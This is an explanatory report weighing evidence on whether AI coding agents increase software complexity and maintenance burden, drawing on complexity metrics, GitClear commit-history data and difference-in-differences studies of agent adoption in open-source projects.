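# Do AI coding agents increase long-run software complexity and maintenance burden?

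## What complexity and maintenance burden mean, and what is being claimed

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a task in ordinary language, such as adding a refund button to a shop's website, and changes the software until the task appears done. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses each step. Use of these agents spread quickly from late 2024, and many of the engineers who work with them suspect that in exchange for speed they are getting code that works today but is longer, more repetitive and harder to change than code written by people. Engineers disagree about whether this holds over the years that software stays in use. Most of the terms they use in this debate are much older than the agents.

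### Codebases, changes and agents

A codebase is the collection of source files behind a piece of software. Most of it consists of functions (called methods in some languages), which are named blocks of code that each do one job. Developers keep the history of a codebase in a version-control system, where each recorded change is a commit. On a shared project, a developer usually groups one or more commits into a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before someone merges it into the main copy. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the software and compare the results with the expected ones. It catches regressions, faults in which a change breaks behaviour that worked before, but only where someone has written a test for that behaviour.

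*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier AI coding tools. Code completion suggests the next line or so as a developer types. A chat assistant answers questions, and the developer applies the answers to the code. With both, a person sees new code in small pieces and decides where it goes. An agent reads files across the codebase, works out how they fit together, edits several of them, runs commands and tests, and tries again if something fails. The developer mainly supervises, and may have to review a single change that spans dozens of files. Cursor, the code editor examined in the paper, added an agent mode in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025. Studies of older completion tools are therefore a poor guide to how agents affect a project.

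### Why most of the cost comes after the first version

The computer scientist Meir Lehman counted every change after a program's first version as maintenance, including repairs, improvements, adaptations and extensions. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of his 1980 paper of the same name, notes that maintenance defined this broadly naturally outweighs the initial work. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) cites estimates that maintenance makes up 50 to 90 percent of total cost. Maintenance burden, in the same broad sense, is the effort needed to understand, fix, adapt and extend code once it exists. Much of that effort goes into reading code. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) cites research that found professional developers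 spend more than half their time understanding programs.

Lehman also gave a reason why the changes never stop. A program that sorts a list has an exact specification and can be finished. Lehman used the term E-type for programs that take over part of a human activity, such as payroll or airline booking software. These programs have to keep changing because tax rules and fares change, and because the programs themselves alter how people work, which leads people to want something different from them.

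Lehman's laws of software evolution grew out of this, and *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) lists eight of them. The most relevant here, the law of increasing complexity, is that an E-type system grows more complex as it evolves unless somebody works to hold complexity steady or reduce it. *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976), a study of the IBM operating system OS/360, contains an early version of this law, framed as rising "entropy". OS/360 usually grew by no more than about 400 modules (separate parts of the program) per release. Three releases exceeded that. One needed an unplanned clean-up release after it, and the other two led to late schedules and disappointing performance, with the system finally splitting in two. Belady and Lehman admitted that the evidence was thin. They had 21 data points and, lacking a better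 measure, defined complexity as the share of modules that developers had touched in a release, which they called "clearly inadequate".

Technical debt is shortcuts or flaws in code that make later changes harder. Suppose a developer saves ten minutes by copying a tax calculation into a second file instead of having both files share one function. When the tax rate changes, someone has to find and edit both copies, and if they miss one, some customers pay the wrong tax. Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does, which here would mean moving the calculation into one shared function. Under Lehman's law, this kind of work is needed to keep complexity from growing. People do little of it unprompted, so human practice is not a very high standard to compare agents against. Neamtiu and colleagues report from an earlier study of theirs that programmers rarely took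 steps meant to reduce complexity, and that complexity mostly fell as a by-product of large redesigns.

### Two ways to score complexity

The older of the two common measures is cyclomatic complexity. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, drew each function as a graph, with blocks of code as nodes and the possible jumps between them as edges. A function with *e* edges and *n* nodes scores *e* − *n* + 2, which McCabe showed equals the number of decision points plus one. A decision point is any place, such as an "if" or a loop, where the program can go one of two ways. The score counts independent paths, a minimal set of routes that can be combined to produce all the others. Counting every route would be impractical, since a run of 25 "if" statements has about 33.5 million routes but a cyclomatic complexity of 26. McCabe suggested a limit of 10 per function, which he called "reasonable,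 but not magical".

Cyclomatic complexity is a fair guide to how many tests a function needs but a weaker guide to how hard the function is to read, so SonarSource, a maker of code-checking tools, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* explains that the metric adds one point for each break in the top-to-bottom flow of the code, plus another for each level of nesting around that break. Shorthand that makes code easier to read adds no points.

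Here are two fragments with three decisions each. The comments show the cognitive points.

```
# Nested
for order in orders:              # +1
    if order.unpaid:              # +2
        if order.overdue:         # +3
            send_reminder(order)

# In sequence
for order in orders:              # +1
    add_to_total(order)
if total > budget:                # +1
    warn_manager()
if month_end:                     # +1
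    print_report()
```

| Fragment | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| In sequence | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

A reader has to keep three conditions in mind at once to follow the innermost line of the nested fragment. If a developer refactors it by merging the two checks into one line, "if order.unpaid and order.overdue", the program sends the same reminders. The cyclomatic score stays at 4, because McCabe counted each condition separately. The cognitive score drops from 6 to 4, with one point for the loop, two for the "if" inside it and one for the "and".

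### Total complexity and complexity per function

McCabe also showed that the complexity of a collection of functions is the sum of their scores. This causes a good deal of confusion in arguments about agents, because the total can rise while the average stays the same or falls. For example, a codebase of 200 functions with an average cyclomatic complexity of 4 has a total of 800. Adding ten average functions raises the total to 840 and leaves the average at 4, so there is more to maintain, but no function has become harder to read. Adding ten trivial functions instead, each with a score of 1, raises the total to 810 and lowers the average to about 3.9.

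Good refactoring can increase total cyclomatic complexity. When a developer splits a function with eight decisions (a score of 9) into two functions with four decisions each, each new function scores 5, so the total rises from 9 to 10. Cognitive complexity avoids some of this because it doesn't add a point for each function. In one of Campbell's examples, three trivial methods have a total cyclomatic complexity of 3 and a total cognitive complexity of 0. But cognitive complexity is still a sum, so it grows with the amount of logic in the codebase.

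Tests of Lehman's law have had the same problem. Neamtiu and colleagues followed nine open-source programs through 705 releases. Total cyclomatic complexity rose in all nine, as they expected, since the programs had grown. When they divided the total by the number of possible pairs of modules, it rose in only three. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of modules, so a program that doubled in every respect would seem to have become half as complex. The average number of calls per function, which does not depend on size in this way, rose in only two. Neamtiu and colleagues concluded that the law did not hold for all nine programs and that nobody could test it properly without a more exact definition of complexity. The meaning of a rise in complexity after a project adopts agents therefore depends heavily on whether the figure is a total or an average, and on how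 much the codebase grew.

### How well the scores predict human effort

Complexity metrics predict how hard code is to understand only moderately well, and they predict some aspects of it hardly at all. The best evidence on cognitive complexity comes from Muñoz Barón and colleagues, who pooled ten experiments in which people tried to understand 427 snippets of code. Higher scores went with longer reading times, with an average correlation of 0.54 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none). That is a good result for this field, since an earlier study of 121 metrics, which they cite, found only one that correlated with time at all, at 0.11. The correlation with people's own ratings of how easy the code was to understand was weaker, at −0.29. The correlation with the correctness of their answers was only −0.13, and it was positive in some experiments and negative in others. Possibly people took longer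 over hard code and got it right in the end.

Nearly all the snippets were simple. Only two of the ten experiments included any that scored above 15, SonarSource's default threshold for a warning, so there is little evidence about the complex functions that worry engineers most.

Other work raises doubts about the metrics. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) cites models that used measures such as cyclomatic complexity to predict how long people need to understand code, with an average error of about 30 percent. Nesting may also matter less than its weight in the cognitive score implies. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) describes a brain-imaging study in which nested code was not always harder to follow, while clever algorithms made of simple parts took more mental effort than their low scores suggested.

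All of this concerns understanding code, which is only part of maintaining it. For maintenance as a whole, the main dispute is whether complexity scores add any information to a line count. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) cites critics who say they don't, because longer code contains more decisions and the other metrics add nothing new once length is accounted for. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) offers a partial answer, noting that some researchers found the metrics fail mainly for whole files or classes, while cyclomatic complexity does help predict trouble in single functions. Even if the critics are right, the concern about agents remains, because code length itself would then be the warning sign.

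### The argument in four premises

Engineers often state the worry in one breath: agents pile up technical debt. Spelled out, it is an argument with four premises.

1. Agents lead to more code, and more repetitive code, than a project would otherwise contain.
2. That code is structurally more complex.
3. It makes later changes costlier.
4. Cheaper maintenance by agents does not cancel the cost.

If all four hold, agents increase the long-run maintenance burden. Each needs its own evidence.

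The premise about quantity compares the amount of code produced with agents to the amount that would have been produced without them. Codebases grew for decades before agents existed, so growth alone doesn't prove the premise, and neither does extra code that adds features. Duplication, where the same logic appears in several places, is a better sign. The copies can be identical text or different text that does the same thing, which is much harder to detect. Researchers also track code churn, the share of new code that someone rewrites or deletes soon after it is committed, often within two weeks.

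Structural complexity must rise per function, or at least after adjusting for code size, to count as more than growth. Researchers measure it with the two scores above and with static-analysis warnings, which a program produces by checking code for possible faults or poor practices without running it.

Such measures track human effort too loosely to show how hard later changes will be. The direct way to find out is to have someone attempt the next change. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with agents as the maintainers in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, and most of the traditional metrics did not explain why some of the changes failed. Code can therefore be hard to change without looking complex. He et al. propose a mechanism that operates over months, in which a burst of output leaves behind warnings and complexity that later slow the project down.

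The last premise is about cost, and people who argue over it often have different comparisons in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent-written code takes 1.5 times as much work to change as clean code, and that agents halve the cost of each unit of work. A change then costs 25 percent less than it did before agents, so the project is better off than it was. But agents would also halve the cost of changing clean code, so each change costs 50 percent more than it would if agents had kept the codebase simple. Both comparisons assume that agents can keep maintaining the code by themselves. Where they get stuck, a person has to step in and understand code that perhaps nobody has read closely.

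A further claim is that the way AI companies train agents contributes to the problem, though the four premises can be true without it. In much of this training, the model attempts a programming task and receives a score, the reward signal, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether the test suite passes, a ten-line fix and a two-hundred-line fix get the same score, and tidying the code without changing its behaviour adds nothing. Other possible causes are that models learn from human code, which contains plenty of repetition, that users tend to ask for features and seldom for clean-up, and that reviewers may approve a very large change without checking it carefully. The remedy depends on the cause, because AI companies control the training, while a team that uses agents can change only its own instructions and reviews.

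## Code churn and duplication in commit histories

The premise about the quantity and repetitiveness of code is the easiest of the four to examine at scale, because version control records every line added, changed or deleted. Most of the figures that engineers quote come from GitClear, which sells tools for measuring developers' work. Its yearly reports show that since 2021 developers have moved existing code much less and copied code more, but the evidence that AI tools caused this is weaker.

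### How GitClear classifies changed lines

Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, set out the method. They discard trivial edits, such as changes in spacing, and sort the remaining changed lines into six types:

- Added lines are new, and distinct from anything they might replace.
- Updated lines are existing lines in which about three words or fewer have changed.
- Deleted lines disappear and do not come back for at least two weeks.
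- Moved lines turn up in a different file or function with the same content.
- Copied lines appear with identical content in several files or functions within one commit.
- Find-and-replace lines come from swapping the same piece of text in three or more places.

GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring because developers usually make code reusable by moving it. For example, if the refund page needs a tax calculation that sits inside the checkout page, a developer can move the calculation into a function that both pages call. But GitClear counts a line as moved only if its wording stays the same, so it counts code rewritten during refactoring as other types of change. Agents often generate code afresh where a person would cut and paste, so their refactoring may look rarer than it is. The measure also includes some changes that involve no reuse, such as splitting a long file in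 two.

The copied-line measure has a bigger gap because it looks for copies only within a single commit. If the developer pastes the tax calculation into the refund page, GitClear counts the new lines as added, not copied, because the original was committed earlier. The measure therefore misses much of the duplication that people worry about with agents, where new code repeats something already in the codebase. Harding and Kloster guessed that the true amount of copying might be about double what they measured.

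Churn is a separate measure that can apply to lines of several types. GitClear uses the two-week limit and counts only lines that a developer has already pushed to the shared repository. Harding and Kloster interpret churn as work that was incomplete or wrong when the developer pushed it. Churn also depends on working habits, because fixing a draft creates churn only if the developer has already pushed it. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025), an article from a publication for engineering managers, mentions that GitClear found the time between commits shrinking. Some of the rise in churn may therefore come from developers pushing drafts that they used to keep on their own machines.

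### What the yearly reports found

Harding and Kloster analysed 153 million changed lines from January 2020 to December 2023, drawn from GitClear's commercial customers and popular open-source projects. Churn rose from 3.3 to 5.5 percent, with most of the increase in 2023. Later GitClear figures, in LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), compare 2022 with 2025. The figures below are percentages of changed lines. The six types of change total roughly 100, and churn overlaps with them.

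| Source | Year | Moved | Copied | Added | Deleted | Updated | Find/replace | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding and Kloster | 2020 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 39.2 | 19.5 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| | 2021 | 24.8 | 8.4 | 39.5 | 19.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| | 2022 | 20.5 | 9.4 | 41.0 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| | 2023 | 16.9 | 10.5 | 42.3 | 21.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| LeadDev | 2022 | 20.6 | 9.6 | 40.9 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
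| | 2025 | 6.9 | 16.9 | 44.3 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

Harding and Kloster also forecast that churn would reach 7.1 percent in 2024, about double its 2021 level. They used a GPT-4 model to fit a curve to the earlier years. Churn in 2025 was 5.1 percent, well below their forecast for 2024.

The second report, GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), extended the series to 211 million lines and to the end of 2024. Bowley (2025) noted in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* that moved lines fell below 10 percent in 2024, down 44 percent from 2023. In 2021 there were about three moved lines for every copied one. Copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time in 2024, and by 2025 they did so by more than two to one.

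The 2025 report is also the source of much larger figures for duplicated blocks, which are runs of five or more repeated lines. GitClear advertised "4x more code cloning", while LeadDev's article on the report gives both an eightfold increase during 2024 and a level ten times that of two years earlier. These figures can't all be for the same comparison. Accounts of churn also vary. *The hidden costs of coding with generative AI* (2026) reports that churn doubled from 2020 to 2024, which would put it at about 6.6 percent if it started at the 3.3 percent in the first report. The shares of moved and copied lines are a better guide to the size of the shift because they come with their starting levels.

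GitClear's 2026 report, produced with the developer-tools company GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), which includes an interview with Harding, gives these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Runs of five or more repeated lines | +81% |
| Moved lines | Existing code put to use elsewhere | −70% |
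| Legacy refactoring | Updates to, or removal of, code that nobody had touched for over a year | −74% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Error masking | Code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause | +47% |

LeadDev gives 2023 as the starting year for legacy refactoring but compares duplication and moved lines only with "pre-AI" times. The baseline year matters because the share of moved lines had already fallen by about a third between 2021 and 2023. A 70 percent fall from the 2021 share would put moved lines at about 7 percent of changes, much the same as in 2025, while the same fall from 2023 would put them at about 5 percent and mean that the decline had continued.

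The drop in function calls is in some ways better evidence than the drop in moved lines, since reusing code normally means calling it. The rise in error masking adds a different kind of burden. For example, a payment function that receives an empty order can stop with an error, or it can mask the problem by returning zero and letting the program continue. Harding complains that maintainers later have to work out which of these safeguards somebody added for a reason. Harding also found the 2026 data somewhat encouraging, because duplication had grown less than before and churn had grown only somewhat.

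### Whether AI tools caused the shift

All of these comparisons are between years, with no control group of similar teams that didn't use AI. To link churn to AI, Harding and Kloster assumed that the prevalence of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, was 0 percent in 2021, 5 to 10 percent in 2022 and 30 percent in 2023. They then calculated a correlation of 0.98 between Copilot's prevalence and churn. With so few yearly data points, almost any two things that rose over those years would correlate about as strongly.

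The timing weakens the claim about moved lines in particular. Their share fell by about 17 percent in 2022 and again in 2023, although Harding and Kloster assume that Copilot use had at least tripled by then. Something else was probably reducing refactoring in 2022 and may have continued to do so. The figures up to 2024 are also a poor guide to the effects of agents, because they mostly reflect completion tools and chat assistants.

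GitClear's mix of customers and projects also changes over time, so a trend could come from new repositories joining the data. Both sources in the first table cover 2022, which allows a partial check. Their figures for moved and copied lines that year agree to within 0.2 percentage points, so those two series seem fairly robust. Their churn figures, 4.0 and 3.3 percent, differ by nearly half the rise from 2022 to 2023, which makes the churn series much less reliable.

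The moved share can also fall without developers moving fewer lines, because the six types add up to 100 percent and a large increase in new lines shrinks the other shares. For this to explain the whole drop from 20.6 to 6.9 percent, the total number of changed lines would have had to triple between 2022 and 2025. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* reports a 9 percent rise in median developer productivity over those years. Productivity is not the same as line count, but 9 percent is so far from a tripling that developers very probably did move fewer lines.

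GitClear can now answer part of the objection about calendar years, because it identifies AI-assisted commits and can compare them with others from the same period. But its headline results are still changes over time, and they are harder to attribute to AI because only a quarter of all commits in the 2026 report had AI assistance. Suppose that commits are all about the same size and that those without AI haven't changed. For total duplication to rise by 81 percent, AI-assisted commits would need about 4.2 times as much duplication as the rest, which is high but possible. Under the same assumptions, AI-assisted commits couldn't account for the reported 70 percent fall in moved lines, because the total would fall by only 25 percent even if they contained none.

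Several things could explain this. AI-assisted commits may be much larger than others, the tagging may miss code that developers paste in from a chatbot, or the one-quarter figure may be an average over years in which AI use was growing. Developers may instead be refactoring less in all of their work. Comparing tagged and untagged commits in the same repositories would help distinguish these explanations. He and colleagues compared projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not, and found no statistically significant effect on duplication.

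GitClear also has a commercial interest. Harding and Kloster end by recommending developer analytics tools, including their own, for detecting the problems they describe. Harding has since argued that the company's findings have been closer to those of AI skeptics than of enthusiasts, and that it reports benefits just as readily. The January 2026 study below is fairly favourable to AI, which partly supports this. But GitClear sells measurement tools, so it gains from any result, good or bad, that makes managers want to measure AI use.

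### Heavy users compared with non-users

*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) measured AI use directly, with data from the companies behind Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent). It covers 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) at commercial companies between September and December 2025. The last row shows churned lines divided by Diff Delta, GitClear's score for durable, substantive code change.

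| Per week | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Diff Delta in test code | 37 | 147 | 540 |
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Minutes of review by colleagues | 133 | 416 | 482 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per 100 Diff Delta | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |

Regular users had more than nine times the churn of non-users, while their output, averaged over several measures, was only 4.2 times as high. They copied 4.1 times as many lines, so their code was no more repetitive for its quantity, at least by a measure that counts only copies within a commit. This is surprising given the yearly figures. Harding attributes it to the heaviest users being mostly senior engineers who notice duplicates and remove them. He predicted that by the end of 2026 duplication would be highest among moderate users, as junior and intermediate developers,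 who are worse at spotting duplicates, took up the tools.

Harding doubts that AI accounts for most of the gap in output. He gives three other explanations:

- Senior engineers, who tend to commit more and touch more of the codebase, are often early adopters.
- Startups adopt new tools quickly, and the median startup developer produces 89 percent more durable code than the median developer at a large company.
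- Developers may turn to AI most in weeks when they have few meetings and a lot to build.

Harding compared regular users' output with their own output in the same weeks of 2024 and found a rise of only about 25 percent. Most of the fourfold difference therefore probably reflects who uses AI and where they work. The ninefold churn figure compares the same groups, so it has the same problem. The part about seniority is itself a guess. GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect* explains that the researchers had no job titles and inferred seniority from patterns of behaviour.

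Power users, who used AI the most, had less churn relative to their output than regular users, and only about 1.4 times as much as non-users. If AI use drove churn in a simple way, they should have had the most. This is another reason for caution, although Harding warns that the group was very small.

It is also unclear how much of the churn is bad. Developers rewrite recent code because it was faulty, because a client changed their mind, or because they found a better design while writing the first draft. Harding suggests that senior developers use AI to produce a rough version and then polish it heavily before review, which would fit with colleagues' review time rising less than output. If so, some of the extra churn is clean-up that keeps debt from building up, and a team with little churn might be leaving its rough drafts unpolished. Harding lists the link between churn and bug-fixing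 as a subject for later research. Until someone establishes that link, churn is better evidence of how people work with AI than of how good the resulting code is.

Random assignment would control for the confounders. GitHub randomly gave half of 202 developers, all with at least five years of experience, access to Copilot, and found that this half wrote more functional and more readable code. However, GitHub sells Copilot, and each participant completed only one task, writing parts of a web server. A single task leaves little time for duplication to build up across a codebase.

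### Duplicates that share no text

Everything above relies on matching text, and a language model can repeat existing logic without repeating any text. These two Python functions both add up the unpaid orders:

```
def total_unpaid(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if not order.paid:
            total += order.amount
    return total

def outstanding_balance(invoices):
    return sum(i.amount for i in invoices if not i.paid)
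```

The two functions have no lines in common, so a search for repeated lines finds nothing. Replacing all the variable names with placeholders doesn't help either, because the functions are built differently. Researchers call such pairs Type-4 clones. These clones cause the same maintenance problem as pasted copies.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Code, Less Reuse* that agents are especially prone to duplicating code, since people tend to duplicate it by pasting while a model writes it out again. To test this, they used AIDev, a dataset that includes pull requests written by agents. They took 617 pull requests, some by agents and some by people, from crewAI, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents.

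For each pull request, they collected the functions that already existed in the codebase and the functions that the pull request added. They left out functions that a refactoring detector identified as merely moved or renamed. A model trained on code then turned each function into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that functions with similar purposes should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures the similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction. The redundancy score of a pull request is the highest cosine between any new function *f* and any existing function *g*:

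score = max over *f* of ( max over *g* of cos(v(*f*), v(*g*)) )

If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the pull request scores 0.7. Huang and colleagues used the maximum rather than the average because one duplicate of an important function is enough to cause trouble later.

The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a ratio of almost 1.9, and the difference was highly statistically significant. The gap came mainly from scores between 0.3 and 0.8, which suggest that functions are related but not necessarily interchangeable, so the result does not mean that agents wrote nearly twice as many true duplicates. Because the score uses a maximum, a pull request that adds twenty functions also has more chances of a high score than one that adds two, and the formula does not adjust for this. The finding comes from a single Python project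 because the method takes a lot of computing power.

Conventional metrics alone would have given much less reason for concern about the agents' code. Across a wider set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents and people added almost the same number of lines per changed file, about 24 and 23. Agents removed fewer lines per file, 16.6 against 25.5, but Huang and colleagues do not mark that difference as statistically significant. Cyclomatic complexity was also similar.

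Reviewers did not seem bothered by the redundant code. Huang and colleagues used a model to label the emotions in human review comments from the wider set of projects. Most comments were neutral for both groups, but those on agents' pull requests showed more joy and sadness, while those on people's pull requests showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful, so they miss duplicates. That is possible, but reviewers may also see little point in getting angry at a program. The study doesn't settle the question, because the emotion scores cover many projects and the redundancy scores only one, and Huang and colleagues did not check whether reviewers had missed the duplicates in particular pull requests.

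## How code complexity changes after a project adopts agents

GitClear's trends have no control group, so they can't show how the same projects would have changed without AI. Several research teams have tried to estimate this for complexity by comparing open-source projects that adopted an agent with similar projects that did not. Their main estimates all show complexity rising after adoption, by 3 to 53 percent. Much of this range arises because some teams measured the complexity of whole codebases, which also grew, while others measured the average complexity per function. When measured per function or adjusted for size, the rise is roughly 3 to 11 percent.

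### How the comparison works

Most active codebases grow with or without an agent, so comparing a project before and after adoption would be misleading. Difference-in-differences compares the change in adopters with the change over the same months in similar projects that have not adopted. Suppose total complexity goes from 1,000 to 1,500 in a project that adopts an agent, and from 1,000 to 1,200 in a similar project that doesn't. Judging by the second project, the first would have reached 1,200 without the agent, so the estimated effect is 1,500 / 1,200, or +25 percent, instead of the +50 percent from a before-and-after comparison.

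Lasting differences between the two projects, such as one team being more skilled, cancel out if they affect only the level of complexity and not its growth. The method relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the two groups would have changed at the same rate if neither had adopted agents. Nobody can test this directly, so researchers check whether the groups changed at the same rate before adoption. Even if a project passes that check, the estimate can be wrong. For example, if a team adopts an agent because it is about to build many new features, the agent's estimated effect will include growth that would have happened anyway.

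He et al. used this method to study Cursor. They searched GitHub for projects with at least ten stars (user bookmarks) and a Cursor configuration file, which gives the AI written instructions about the project. They treated the date the file was committed as the date of adoption, and found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. To find controls, they used a model to predict each project's chance of adopting Cursor from its past activity, then matched each adopter with non-adopters that used the same programming language and had a similar predicted chance. This gave them 1,380 controls.

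The adopting projects and the controls were imperfectly matched. Adopters averaged about 500 days old when they adopted, compared with 680 for the controls, and had about three times as many stars. Young, popular projects may well grow faster than others, although the trends before adoption passed the usual tests in the main analysis.

The projects adopted Cursor in different months, which economists call staggered adoption. An event that affects every project in the same month, such as the release of a new model, is therefore less likely to be mistaken for an effect of Cursor. But staggered adoption is a problem for two-way fixed effects, an older method that uses projects that have already adopted Cursor as controls for later adopters. If Cursor is still pushing up complexity in the early adopters, the method underestimates its effect on the later ones.

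He and colleagues avoided this with a method from the economists Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess. It has two steps:

1. Using only months without Cursor, fit a model of the outcome:

   log(outcome) = project effect + month effect + adjustments

   The adjustments cover conditions that change over time, such as lines of code and the number of contributors.

2. Use the model to predict each month after adoption as if the project had not adopted, and average the gaps between the actual and predicted values.

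### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

He and colleagues also checked their results with two other estimators. One is the older two-way method. The other, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters and then averages those estimates. The table gives the percentage change in each outcome after adoption. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

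| Outcome | Main estimate | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway–Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | (+2.6) | +17.8 | (−0.7) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6 | +82.7 | +53.6 |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3 | +18.5 | (−10.5) |
| Share of duplicated lines | (+7.0) | (+1.6) | (−0.3) |
| Total cognitive complexity | +41.6 | +26.0 | (−3.8) |

Some passages of the paper give 25 percent for complexity, but both the main results table and the appendix have 41.6.

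The increase in output was short-lived. Lines added were 281 percent higher than predicted in the first month and 48 percent higher in the second, with no significant gain after that. Warnings and complexity remained elevated. This is partly because lines added counts only each month's new code, while complexity is measured across the whole codebase, so one month of heavy output can raise complexity permanently unless someone later removes or simplifies the code.

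All three estimators show a rise in output, but not all show a fall in quality. He et al. point out that many of the monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects, which makes the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimates imprecise. But imprecision doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 95 percent confidence interval for complexity, calculated from the standard error in the appendix, runs from about −23 to +20 percent and excludes the main estimate of +41.6 percent.

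The two methods also differ in what they adjust for, which may matter more. The main method adjusts for conditions in every month, including lines of code, while the Callaway–Sant'Anna version adjusts only for conditions before adoption. Adopting Cursor changes how many lines a project has, and adjusting for something the treatment itself changes can bias the result. Econometricians have not settled when such adjustments help, so He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results. The 41.6 percent figure depends on a choice of method that reasonable researchers could make differently.

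Most of the rise in warnings seems to concern how the code reads rather than whether it works. He et al. counted new warnings per project per month in a convenience sample, before and after adoption. The largest increases were in naming conventions (from 12 to 33), general tidiness (7 to 23), complexity (8 to 23) and style (15 to 29). Logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7, security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8, and warnings about misuse of programming interfaces fell. These counts have no control group and do not adjust for the amount of new code.

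### How much of the rise is growth

Since total complexity rises with the size of a codebase, He and colleagues fitted a second model to separate the effect of growth from changes in the code's structure. It predicts a project's monthly complexity from the previous month's complexity, the project's size, its recent output and whether it had adopted Cursor. Because output and complexity can affect each other, they used the generalized method of moments, which here relies on output from two and three months earlier to isolate the effect of output on complexity.

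Codebase size explained most of the variation in both warnings and complexity. With size held fixed, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9 percent higher (95 percent confidence interval roughly 3 to 16 percent). The main estimate had also adjusted for lines of code, so it is unclear why size accounts for so much more of the rise in the second model. This discrepancy is another reason not to rely heavily on the 41.6 percent estimate.

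The second model includes the previous month's complexity, so its 9 percent estimate is the immediate effect of Cursor, and the eventual effect should be somewhat larger. The coefficients are 0.852 on size and 0.086 on Cursor. If complexity grows in proportion to size in the long run, the eventual effect is 0.086 / 0.852 = 0.101 on the log scale, or about 11 percent.

In *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured complexity per function. They searched for configuration files from Cursor, Claude Code and other agents, found 1,888 projects that had adopted agents, and based their main analysis on the 603 with a genuine history before adoption. Per function, cognitive complexity rose by about 11 percent in Python projects, and cyclomatic complexity rose by 3 to 4 percent across all languages.

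Xu and colleagues describe the Python figure as a quarter of the prior estimate (11 percent against 41.6 percent). But a total and an average can rise by such different amounts in the same code. For example, a hypothetical codebase of 1,000 functions that average 5 points each has a total of 5,000. If it grows to 1,280 functions that average 5.55 points, the total rises 42 percent, to about 7,100, while the average rises 11 percent.

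The figure for cyclomatic complexity is even lower, perhaps because that score ignores nesting. The samples also differ in programming language (the cognitive complexity result covers only Python), mix of agents, and amount of project history.

Xu and colleagues mainly examined whether agents drive away newcomers, either by taking the easy tasks that beginners start with or by making the code harder to read. They found no significant fall in the number of newcomers, even in the groups of projects where complexity had clearly risen. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026), a study of 11,097 projects, reports that newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points after adoption, while the number of human contributors did not change significantly. The two results are compatible because newcomers' share can fall when other activity grows. A rise of a few percent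 in complexity per function therefore doesn't seem to put people off contributing, though newcomers who rely on agents themselves may never read much of the code.

### Whether the extra complexity slows projects down

He and colleagues also ran the second model in the other direction, to see whether complexity and warnings in one month reduce the number of lines added in the next. They do, but the size of the effect needs correcting. The text of the paper gives a fall of 64.5 percent when complexity doubles and 50.3 percent when warnings double. The coefficients in the table are −0.718 and −0.588. If the variables are logarithms, as in the paper's other analyses, multiplying complexity by *k* multiplies later output by *k* to the power of −0.718. Doubling then gives:

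- For complexity, 2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61, a fall of about 39 percent.
- For warnings, 2^(−0.588) ≈ 0.67, a fall of about 33 percent.

Another calculation in the paper supports this reading. In the same model, Cursor raises lines added by 184 percent, to 2.84 times the baseline. He and colleagues calculate that a roughly threefold increase in complexity, or a fivefold increase in warnings, would cancel this gain. If the calculation uses logarithms, complexity would have to reach 4.3 times its old level, or warnings 5.9 times theirs. Those are increases of about 3.3 and 4.9 times the starting amount, close to the paper's figures.

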